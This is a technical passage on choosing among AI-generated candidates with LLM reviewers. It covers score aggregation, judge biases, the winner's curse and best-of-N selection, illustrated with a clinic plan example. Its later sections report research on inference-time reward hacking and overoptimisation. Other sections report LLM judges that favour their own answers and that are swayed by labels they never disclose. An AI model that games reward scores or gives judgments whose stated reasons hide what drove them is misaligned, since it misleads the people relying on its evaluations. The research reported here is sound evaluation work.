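Scoring each response several times can break ties with less compute. When Landesberg averaged five scores per response, the share of requests with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two responses when they were close gave 87% of the accuracy gain, with an average of 7.7 calls per request instead of 20. Rescaling the scores afterwards while preserving their order does not help, because equal scores stay equal.

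### Inferring which reviewers to trust

With several reviewers, the program also has to combine their scores. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* by Chen and colleagues presents LLM-PeerReview, a method that does this without correct answers to learn from. In the main test, four small models with seven or eight billion parameters reviewed their own and one another's answers.

The reviewers score the answers in overlapping groups of three and see each group in both orders. Each answer therefore gets six marks from each reviewer, and the program averages them. With sixteen candidates, this format would take 32 calls per reviewer. In a test on 200 questions from each of four datasets, the average result was 66.8% with this format, up from 59.7% when answers were scored separately. Seeing the answers side by side probably helped, but averaging six marks instead of using one may also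 have helped.

The simple version of LLM-PeerReview gives all reviewers equal weight. A second version uses a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each answer has a true but unknown score, and that each reviewer has a table of probabilities for giving each mark to an answer with each true score. The program starts by treating the average marks as the true scores. It estimates every reviewer's table from them, uses the tables to improve its estimate of the true scores, and repeats these two steps until the results settle. The estimate for one answer is:

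P(true score is k) ∝ (share of answers with score k) × Π P(reviewer's mark, if the true score is k)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and Π multiplies the probabilities for all the reviewers. A reviewer that gives nearly everything a 5 has almost the same probability of giving each mark whatever the true score is, so its marks barely affect the result.

On the full test, equal weights averaged 67.4% and inferred weights 67.8%, with most of the difference coming from a set of competition maths problems. The best single model answered 62.7% correctly or well enough to beat a reference answer, and the best single reviewer reached 66.4% when choosing among the four answers. One good reviewer using the three-answer format therefore achieved most of the gain over the best single model.

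Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the reviewers' errors are independent once the true score is fixed. Suppose half of all answers are good, and each reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. One approval makes the odds that an answer is good 4.5 to 1, and two independent approvals make them about 20 to 1. But if the second reviewer always copies the first, the odds should still be 4.5 to 1. These weights, like others inferred from agreement, would also overrate reviewers who share the same taste.

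It also needs many scored answers to estimate the tables. Chen and colleagues pooled the scores from whole datasets. On a scale with ten possible marks, each reviewer's table has ninety independent entries, but the clinic's reviewers would give only sixteen marks each, so equal weights are probably the better choice for a single request.

### Scores from a model's probabilities

A program can also ask a model whether A or B is better and read the probabilities of the two possible replies, which show how strong the preference is. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) combined these probabilities from only some of the pairs and matched the performance of using all of them. The method worked less well with plain A-or-B choices, and some commercial models do not reveal their probabilities.

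Another way is to measure how probable a model finds the candidate's own text. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tested this in August 2026 on 1,323 scientific papers. For each paper, seven open models received the background, the research question and one of sixteen hypotheses, of which only one was the paper's own. The score was the average surprise per token:

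score = −(1/T) Σ ln P(token, given the preceding text)

T is the number of tokens in the hypothesis, and a lower score is better. A variant used the model's raw outputs before they were converted into probabilities. For comparison, GPT-5 read all sixteen hypotheses in one prompt and ranked the five most plausible.

The probability scores put the right hypothesis first for 33% of papers on average, and the raw outputs did about equally well, compared with 17% for GPT-5 and 6% for random choice. The best combination of model and score, which used a Llama model with one billion parameters, reached 53%, but it was picked from fourteen combinations after the results were known. GPT-5's rankings were not worse than chance, although Rajwal and colleagues report that the right hypothesis beat only 37% of its rivals in them, where random order would give 50%. The 37% comes from counting every hypothesis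 missing from the top five as last, and placing the missing ones at random would give about 57%.

This is one test of one prompted model with one prompt, which asked the model to rank all sixteen hypotheses and then give only the top five. Experts wrote the real hypotheses, so the probability scores may have partly rewarded better writing. Memorization of the papers is a less likely explanation, because the best results came from models whose training data ended before the papers appeared.

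The method could work differently in ensemble selection. If a model wrote all sixteen of the clinic's plans, the probabilities it assigned would tend to be highest for the most typical plan, even if an unusual one were better. Probability scores may be useful alongside reviewers' judgements, preferably if they come from a different model, but this experiment does not show that they can replace reviewers.

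### Choosing a format

The number of candidates determines which formats are practical. With fewer than five, comparing all pairs in both orders takes at most twelve calls per reviewer. With more, it is usually better to score every candidate once with a short rubric and use the remaining calls to compare candidates with close scores. Ranking a long list in one prompt takes only one call per reviewer, but the evidence for it is weak, so it is best kept for a rough first cut.

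| Calls per candidate | Candidates clearly differ | Candidates are close |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | One rubric score each | One rubric score each, with ties broken at random |
| 2 to 4 | One rubric score each, saving the remaining calls | Rubric scores, then repeated scores or comparisons near the cut-off |
| 5 or more | Repeated rubric scores if the decision is important | Swiss or targeted comparisons in both orders, then a Bradley–Terry fit |

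The clinic could score its sixteen plans once and accept the top two. It could then compare the plans ranked third to sixth in pairs, in both orders, and keep the best two. That takes 16 + 12 = 28 calls per reviewer instead of 240. If reversing the order of two plans reverses the verdict, the program should treat the pair as tied. If there are past requests with known outcomes, testing both scores and comparisons on them is safer than relying on a general rule. The test should measure recovery among similar candidates.

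## When reviewers reward polish over substance

Much of the bias that reviewers share comes from surface features, which a writer could change without making an answer more useful. These features include length, formatting, tone, citations, labels such as "expert" or "new", and resemblance to the reviewer's own writing.

### Why the shortcut usually works

Surface features are easy to spot, and they usually correlate with quality. People who know a subject well tend to write about it clearly and cite their sources. A model that has learned this correlation from its training data will choose well as long as the better candidates are also better presented.

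Reviewer scores are a poor guide to quality when candidates differ mainly in polish. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and polish, which vary independently. Among rough first drafts, quality might have a standard deviation of 2 points and polish 1 point. Quality then accounts for 2² / (2² + 1²), or 80%, of the variance in scores. After selection removes the weak drafts, the standard deviation of quality might fall to 0.5 points while that of polish stays at 1. Quality then accounts for only 20% of the variance, even though the reviewer judges the same way as before.

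### Changing one feature at a time

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same bias tests on two older LLM judges and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge picked the better of two answers, then judged the pair again after a change such as padding or an invented source. Some verdicts change even when a judge sees the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured how often this happens and subtracted it. The table shows the remaining changes per hundred verdicts.

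| Change to the pair | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
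| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |

Position bias, the best-known fault of LLM judges, has almost disappeared from the newer models. Mentioning famous names or claiming majority support also has little effect on their judgments.

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose padded answers more often, but the 2026 models choose them less often, which hurts good answers that happen to be wordy. The newer models' preference may not strictly be a bias, because both answers in this test were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which padding reduces.

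The newer models also disfavoured answers with invented citations. Some of these citations were absurd, including a quotation in which Nelson Mandela discusses a bird leaving its nest, so rejecting the answers may be sound judgement. The experiment included no real sources for comparison, and answers that cite genuine studies could get a different result.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the share of verdicts in its favour fell by 55 to 77 percentage points among the 2026 models. One angry solution to a school maths problem began "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" before giving the correct total. Such rewrites probably also make an answer less clear, so these figures may overstate the effect of tone alone. A larger panel would help little, because some rewrites misled almost every judge and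 others almost none.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each answer instead of text. In most tests, the added feature reversed 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. Surface features mostly decide close calls, consistent with the arithmetic above. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations in the better answer, which also reversed confident verdicts.

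### Formatting, confidence and labels

The best evidence on formatting and confident tone comes from slightly older models. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had already compared and rewrote both so that the worse answer gained a feature and the better one lost it. A strong model confirmed that the better answer was still better. The table shows how many previously correct verdicts became wrong.

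| Feature of the worse answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 66% | 11% | 23% | 31% |
| Attractive formatting | 41% | 22% | 18% | 14% |
| Confident tone | 35% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Specific-looking details | 46% | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Citations | 28% | 3% | 11% | 6% |

Every feature misled the stronger models much less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but formatting and length still misled them fairly often. The figures include verdicts that would have changed by chance. Across all twelve features that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by more than 21.

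Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal this weakness. Zhou and colleagues compared two reward models that were each right on about 83% of the original pairs. The added features reversed 23% of one model's correct choices and 11% of the other's.

Labels can change a verdict even when the text stays the same. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached labels to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other was labelled 1950. With the labels reversed, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. When the labels were "human expert" and "unknown source", the figures were 62% and 44%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about half as sensitive to the dates.

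The judges never mentioned a label when explaining their verdicts, so reading their reasons would not have exposed the problem. Famous names had only a weak effect on the 2026 models, which suggests that labels may matter less now, but those tests did not include dates or expertise. A program can avoid the risk by removing such labels before review.

Lists of known biases are also likely to be incomplete. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used one model to search for features that mislead another. The biases it found included preferences for unusual information and for wording that exactly matches a source. It found 48 biases in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 19 in a 14-billion-parameter version. Any rise in the error rate counted as a bias, so some of these are probably due to chance.

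### Reviewers that favour their own answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested self-preference in eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, shown without names and in random order.

A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher on average. All eight models favored their own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest. The effect appeared with and without a scoring rubric, and it shrank by only 0.09 places when the models could see who had written each answer. It was about half as large in simulated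 consultations with patients.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies overestimated self-preference. A judge that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, so it sometimes votes for its own wrong answer out of uncertainty rather than self-preference. To measure this effect, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model.

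On a set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 38% probability of being the better one, only 5 percentage points more than it gave the other models' inferior answers. The larger Qwen2.5-32B gave its own inferior answers an average of 22%, which was 12 points more than it gave the other models'. Only about half of the earlier findings the researchers re-examined were still statistically significant.

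Uncertainty alone does not explain Ansari and colleagues' results. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own in the middle on average. It would therefore seem to favour a weak answer of its own and underrate a strong one, but all eight models favoured their own. Shared beliefs could explain more of the effect, because a model that recommends the wrong drug will probably still consider it the right one when reviewing. Self-preference harms selection equally whatever its cause.

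Self-preference can extend to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters*, a 2026 paper on preference within model families, cites earlier work in which judges favoured models from their own family even after an adjustment for quality. This matters most when the candidates come from several models, as in MultiGA. If one model writes all the candidates, a preference for that model's work gives none of them an advantage, though a reviewer might still favour the most typical one.

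### Tidy code with serious faults

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes cases where an LLM judge rated real software higher than a human expert did, on a scale from 1 to 5. In one, a service requested memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under sustained load. The judge praised its conventional style and gave it 4 for robustness, while the expert gave it 1. In another, part of a user interface kept listening for events after the program removed it from the screen, which also used up memory. The judge gave it 4 overall, and the expert gave it 2.

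The third program contained passwords for live systems and discarded every error without reporting it. The judge again gave a score of 4 and described the error handling as defensive. Wahi does not report an expert's score for this program. The judge had noticed the error handling but mistook a fault for a safety feature, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

The same confusion can make a good answer lose. In a contract review, a model correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge marked its answer as a failure because it had not flagged a stray semicolon.

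These individual cases do not show how often such errors occur, but they illustrate why code is harder to judge than it looks. A reviewer can see names, comments and layout on the page, but has to work out what the program will do over time to notice a memory leak. Similarly, a reviewer of the clinic's plans can easily recognise a clear timetable, but has to imagine a working day at the clinic to see that the receptionists have no time to make the calls.

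### Research ideas before and after the work

Attractive proposals mislead human experts too. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked more than a hundred researchers to write or review research ideas about language models. Their LLM system wrote thousands of ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest through pairwise comparisons, which is a form of ensemble selection. Reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the system's ideas more novel than the human experts' ideas.

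The follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), tested how the ideas worked in practice. The team randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper on the result. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

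Writing style probably doesn't explain the early lead, because the first study had used an LLM to put all the ideas into the same style. The content itself seems to have been more impressive on paper than in practice. The study is small, and each researcher's skill also affected the results, though random assignment should have spread that evenly. Likewise, giving all the clinic's plans the same layout won't reveal which one sounds good but would fail.

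### Better choices by one measure

A reviewer can prefer familiar work and still produce good results on average. In *From Replication to Redesign* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to choose among 7,158 papers submitted to another AI conference. The model compared random pairs of papers, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned the results into a ranking.

With enough comparisons, the selected papers averaged 20.0 citations. Papers chosen by human reviewers averaged 19.4, and those chosen using the model's individual ratings averaged 11.4. The ratings did little better than random choice, which averaged 8.6, because most of them were a 6 or a 7.

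The model's comparisons also favoured certain kinds of work. Under them, 12% of papers on learning theory were accepted, compared with 50% under human review, and 56% of papers on robotics, compared with 32%. The model's top papers were closer in topic to other submissions than the human reviewers' top papers were, and the difference was statistically significant at three of the five conferences in this analysis. For the 2024 conference, ten institutions produced 37% of the model's top papers and 27% of the human reviewers'.

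Citations are a weak test of whether this matters, because papers on popular topics and from well-known institutions tend to attract more of them regardless of quality. Acceptance brings publicity, though, which gave the papers people chose an advantage. A program meant to find unusual ideas should therefore not rely on a measure that rewards popularity. The two methods also chose quite different papers. The model accepted 41% of the papers that people had accepted, compared with the 31% expected if it had chosen the same number at random.

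### What reduces each bias

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes position bias. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed the accuracy of decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. These models need the correction because swapping the answers changed 8 to 24 percent of their verdicts, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. For the 2026 LLM judges, the extra calls may no longer be worth making on every pair. A program can first judge a sample of pairs in both orders, then do the same for the rest only if many verdicts change.

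Length control adjusts the overall ranking of models. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which of two responses a judge would prefer if both had the same length. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbots, this raised the correlation with human rankings on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The method needs data from many requests, so it doesn't suit a choice among sixteen plans for one clinic. Because it assumes judges like long answers, such a correction could also make selection worse with newer judges that dislike padding. For a single request, it is simpler to ask for candidates of similar length and format.

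Reference answers give a reviewer something to check against, but they do not remove self-preference. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, a 2026 study of judges that read both images and text, every model tested favoured its own answers, whether or not it had a reference answer. The clinic has no reference answer to give its reviewers.

Rubrics have a mixed record. Wahi tried to correct the lenient code judge by tightening the score definitions and then capping the scores of programs with certain faults, but over four rounds of changes, exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46% to 43%. Very precise criteria don't fully solve the problem either. Ansari and colleagues cite research by Pombal and colleagues (2026) in which self-preference persisted even when judges answered objective yes-or-no questions.

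A rubric can even strengthen a surface bias. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare summaries with the same content. They padded one summary in each pair or gave it a more assertive tone. When the models gave a verdict directly, either change moved 4 to 11 verdicts per hundred towards the altered summary. When the models first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift was 8 to 14. The bias may carry over into broad criteria, because judges can mistake padding for completeness and a confident tone for accuracy. Specific questions such as "Who will send the reminders?" leave less room for this, although a plan can answer them all and still fail.

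The most promising remedy was to require evidence before the verdict. The judges wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the texts. The program then locked the notes, and the judges had to score the summaries from the notes alone. This reduced the shift to between 0 and 2 verdicts per hundred.

Part of the improvement probably came from ties, which the judges declared for 82% to 94% of unaltered pairs. A tie is correct for two summaries with the same content, but it doesn't help a program that has to choose one. Ties can't explain all of the improvement, because the criteria alone also produced many. Tapwal and colleagues tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters, so stronger reviewers may benefit less.

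Wahi's code judge also improved when it had to write its reasons before its score, with no change to the rubric. Exact agreement rose from 43% to 52%, a gain of five programs out of 54, or three compared with the original prompt. Experienced engineers had scored only 15 of the programs, and a model trained to match their scores had labelled the rest. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence on its own.

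Developers who train their own reviewers can target surface biases in training. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer was presented more attractively. They report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving the judges' general ability.

The clinic could remove the authors' names, request plans of similar length, and have reviewers quote the steps that would prevent missed appointments before scoring. At least one reviewer should come from a different model family than the writer. To find out how much presentation still matters, the clinic could run Shin and Sala's test on a few plans, using a model to make only the formatting plainer. The test takes few extra calls, but it can't detect a plan that is persuasive and wrong, because the plainer version would contain the same mistake.

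## Picking the winner or the top fraction

Once every candidate has a score, the program either returns the highest-scoring one or keeps a fixed top fraction for another round. A formula that animal breeders have used since the 1930s gives the average result of either choice.

### The gain from one round

expected gain in true quality = selection intensity × correlation of score with quality × spread of quality

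The gain is the improvement over picking a candidate at random. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the selected candidates' scores lie above the average score. The correlation is measured among candidates for the same request, and the spread is the standard deviation of their true quality.

The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that expected quality rises linearly with score. If the correlation between score and quality is r, a candidate that scores one standard deviation above average has an expected quality r standard deviations above average. Averaging over the selected candidates gives the formula.

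Suppose the clinic's plans differ in how many missed appointments they would prevent each month, with a standard deviation of 10. The table compares perfect reviewers with reviewers whose scores correlate with quality at 0.27, the figure Landesberg measured for GPT-5 within requests.

| Selection | Intensity | Gain at a correlation of 0.27 | Gain with perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | 2.8 appointments | 10.3 appointments |
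| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 4.8 | 17.7 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 3.8 | 14.0 |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 2.2 | 8.0 |

The two percentages are for a large pool. Intensity is slightly lower in a small pool, so keeping four of the clinic's sixteen plans gives an intensity of 1.20, compared with 1.27 for keeping the top quarter of a large pool.

In every row, the imperfect reviewers achieve 27% of the possible gain. Under this formula, recovery equals the correlation within requests. For the six reviewers Landesberg tested, recovery and correlation differed by at most six percentage points, so the formula seems to work well for choosing among four responses.

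It also helps in deciding what to improve. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises the intensity from 1.77 to 3.24, which increases the gain by 83%. Raising the correlation from 0.27 to 0.54 would double the gain with the same 16 candidates. The gain is also proportional to the candidates' spread in quality, so if all 16 plans are equally good, even perfect reviewers gain nothing.

### Why the winner disappoints

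The winning plan's score is usually too high, even if reviewers overrate plans as often as they underrate them. These errors affect which plan comes first, so the winner has probably benefited from them more than the rest. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives an extreme example from auctions. If ten bidders estimate the value of the same item and one of them knows it exactly, that bidder wins only when all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. The winner nearly always overpays, which is why economists call this the *winner's curse*.

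The size of the effect depends on the scores' reliability, meaning the share of their variance that comes from true quality. Suppose that each score is quality plus an error unrelated to quality, that both follow bell curves, and that the errors average zero. The best estimate of a candidate's quality is then:

expected quality = average score + reliability × (score − average score)

The rest of the candidate's lead is error. The winner's expected lead is the selection intensity times the standard deviation of the scores, so on average its score is too high by:

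(1 − reliability) × intensity × standard deviation of scores

Suppose the sixteen plans' scores have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The top score will be about 7.8, but if the reliability is 0.5, the winner's expected quality is only 6.9. Under these assumptions, reliability is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.27 means a reliability of 0.07. The winner would then have an expected quality of 6.1, barely better than a random plan.

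Breeders call this relationship the breeder's equation. If a farmer breeds only from the heaviest bulls and cows, the calves inherit just part of their parents' lead in weight, because some of it came from good feed or luck. The calves' expected lead is their parents' average lead multiplied by heritability, which corresponds to reliability. This is equivalent to the gain formula because reliability times the spread of scores equals the correlation times the spread of quality.

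In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described the effect in business decisions and named it the optimizer's curse. A manager who estimates the value of several projects without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed.

Luck also affects which candidates make the top fraction. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. According to Arbuzov's summary, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If a second panel reviewed the clinic's sixteen plans, it could easily keep a different set of four.

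### Correcting the winner's score

A program can estimate the reliability from its own scores and shrink the winner's lead accordingly. Hu and Tang (2026) tested this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as school maths. The model produced four rewrites at a time, and the researchers measured each one's accuracy on a small set of questions and on a larger set not used for selection. When the small set had 16 questions, the winning rewrite's true lead over its batch was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task.

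To estimate reliability, they subtracted the variation that chance would cause from the variation in the rewrites' measured gains. Shrinking the winners' leads by this estimate brought their average within 0.6 percentage points of the true figure, compared with 5.0 points without the correction. Estimates from a single run were much less precise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

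The clinic could do the same with its 48 marks, after adjusting for reviewers who mark everything high or low. Suppose the plans' average marks have a variance of 1.0, and the three reviewers' marks for the same plan typically have a variance of 1.8. Averaging three marks reduces the noise variance to 1.8 / 3 = 0.6. That leaves 0.4 for real differences between plans, so the reliability is 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4. A plan with an average mark of 8, where the overall average is 6, then has an expected quality of 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. This estimate is probably still too high, because the calculation counts any bias the reviewers share as quality.

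Shrinking each plan's average mark toward the overall mean doesn't change the order if every plan has the same number of reviews, but it can if some plans have more than others. Suppose quality has a mean of 6 and a variance of 1, and the noise in one mark has a variance of 1.5. A single mark then has a reliability of 0.4, and an average of five has a reliability of 0.77. A plan with one mark of 9 has an expected quality of 7.2, while a plan with five marks averaging 8.5 has an expected quality of 7.9. A program that ranks plans by raw average would wrongly pick the first plan.

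Shrinking also helps when the alternative is to change nothing. A change that is truly harmful by one standard error of the measurement still looks like an improvement 16% of the time. Hu and Tang show that if proposed changes are harmful on average, and measurement errors are independent, the program should accept a change only when its measured gain exceeds:

average harm × (variance of the noise / variance of the true effects)

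If changes lower the score by 2 points on average and the noise has four times the variance of the true effects, a change should be accepted only if its measured gain is at least 8 points. This rule maximises the expected improvement from one decision. In full runs with many decisions, the rules that Hu and Tang tested did not reliably beat accepting any measured gain.

### When more candidates make the result worse

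The gain formula assumes that expected quality rises in a straight line with score. Under that assumption, the winner's expected quality keeps rising as the pool grows, even if its score overstates its quality. *Overoptimisation* happens when the relationship bends, so that quality levels off or falls among the highest-scoring outputs. Selecting more strictly can then give worse results.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the standard early measurements in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for true quality, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and used the smaller ones to select answers. As selection became stronger, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose more slowly and could eventually fall. For best-of-N, the change in true quality roughly followed this curve:

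d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection moves the output from what the model would normally write, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks when d = α / (2β). Because d grows slowly, from 1.4 for 16 candidates to 2.4 for 1,000, a run can take a long time to reach the peak.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out when the winner's expected quality must rise and then fall as the number of candidates, N, grows. They replace each score with its percentile among the scores of everything the model might write. The winner's percentile u has density N × u^(N − 1), which concentrates near the top as N grows. The winner is in the top 10% of possible outputs 81% of the time with 16 candidates, and almost always with 64. If expected quality rises with the percentile up to some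 point and then falls, the winner's expected quality has a single peak as N grows.

For example, suppose expected quality rises steadily from 0 at the lowest score percentile to 9 at the 90th, then drops steadily to 4 at the top. This could happen if reviewers give the highest scores to plans that promise impossible results.

| Number of candidates | 1 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
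| Expected quality of the winner | 4.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 |

The best number of candidates is six. With 64, the winner is hardly better than a random plan, even though the correlation between percentile and expected quality is 0.93. A tester who looked only at the correlation would expect excellent results.

If quality starts falling at a low enough percentile, adding even a second candidate lowers the winner's expected quality. Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too broad, because quality can switch between rising and falling more than once as the score increases. Suppose average quality is 5 in the bottom half of the scores, 8 in the next 45%, and 3 in the top 5%, except for the top 0.1%, where it is 10. The winner's expected quality is then 6.3 with one candidate, 6.9 with four, 3.6 with 64 and 7.4 with 1,000. So a fall in quality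 as candidates are added doesn't prove that quality will keep falling.

### Softening the choice

One remedy is to make the top candidate the most likely choice without making it certain. In soft best-of-N, the program draws one of the N candidates at random, with these chances:

chance of picking a candidate ∝ e^(c × score)

When c is 0, every candidate has the same chance of being picked. As c grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With c = 1, three plans with scores of 8, 7 and 6 have chances of 67%, 24% and 9%, respectively.

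Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using scores that matched true quality except at the very top, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when only the top 5% of responses had misleading scores, the best value of c gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-N once there were about 50 candidates. They also tested small reward models trained on preferences with 25% of the labels wrong, and the right value of c again avoided the fall in true quality. When a reward model's scores conflicted with true quality across the whole range, the best setting was c = 0, which ignores the scores.

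The right value is hard to find because the tuning method needs a set of candidates whose true quality is known. In the second experiment, another reward model supplied the true quality. The clinic would need results from past plans, or at least more careful judgements than its reviewers normally make.

### How good is best-of-N?

Best-of-N can make a rare output up to N times as likely. If a model writes a text with probability p, the chance that the text appears among N candidates is at most N × p, and it can win only if it appears. The increase is close to N-fold when the text is very rare and always gets the top score.

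The same limit applies to the reviewers' errors. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reviewers' scores over the model's ordinary outputs. Best-of-N can raise the average squared error by a factor of at most N, so the winner's average error is at most ε√N. If ε is half a point on a ten-point scale, the winner's score could be off by up to 2 points on average with 16 candidates and 5 with 100.

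Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this idea to compare best-of-N with an imaginary better writer. They assume that true quality lies between 0 and R, and that the reviewers' average squared error on ordinary outputs is known to be small. C measures how much more probable the better writer's outputs are under that writer than under the real model, on average. Once N is large enough, best-of-N falls short of the better writer by at most a constant times:

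R × C × ln(R/ε) / N + ε√N

As N grows, the first part shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain something as good as the better writer's work, but the second part grows because there are also more errors to select. The best N is therefore neither very small nor very large.

Huang and colleagues also prove that this limit can't be improved much in general, because in some cases the loss does grow in proportion to ε√N, apart from logarithmic factors. In some cases, no choice of N brings the loss of best-of-N below roughly ε^(2/3), while another method can reach roughly ε. If ε is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, those losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. These are worst cases, and a well-chosen N brings best-of-N close to the best possible result if no single output is far more probable under the better writer.

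Their alternative sets a cut-off and picks candidates in proportion to how far they score above it. A setting called β controls how cautious the method is. The cut-off is the score at which the candidates' average excess equals β, counting those below the cut-off as zero. If four plans score 9, 8, 6 and 5, then β = 1 gives a cut-off of 6.5, and the top two plans have chances of 62.5% and 37.5%. With β = 2, the cut-off drops to 5, and the top three plans have chances of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The full method estimates the cut-off from one batch and applies it to a new one.

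For any fixed β, the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as the program draws more candidates. In tests on school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while that of the cautious method rose and then stayed roughly level.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) disputes how much the weakness of best-of-N matters. Block worked on both papers. Sriraman and Block object to squared error because multiplying every score by ten changes it without changing which candidate is chosen. They instead measure how often the reviewer prefers the worse of two ordinary outputs. They judge the selected output by its win rate, the chance that it beats an ordinary one.

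They prove that, by these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal and the cautious method can do arbitrarily worse. They add that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, tuned best-of-N mostly either gave better results than the cautious method or needed fewer samples. Too many candidates can still lower the win rate, so they propose a variant that penalises choices the original model would rarely make and whose guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

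The two papers measure success differently, so they don't contradict each other. Suppose a plan is slightly better than an ordinary one nine times in ten and disastrous the tenth time. Its win rate is 90%, but its expected quality may be terrible. Win rate suits a company that wants users to prefer its chatbot's responses, while the clinic should probably care more about expected quality. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that good pairwise judgement does not guarantee high expected quality. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, the two measures are equivalent, and best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen.

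### Choosing at random from the top

In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the quantilizer, a simple way to limit the damage from misleading scores. It ranks everything the model might write by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, choosing each output in proportion to how likely the model is to write it. With q = 0.2, it picks from the top 20%.

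Its main advantage is a limit on expected cost, where the cost can be any harm that is never negative:

expected cost with a quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of one ordinary output

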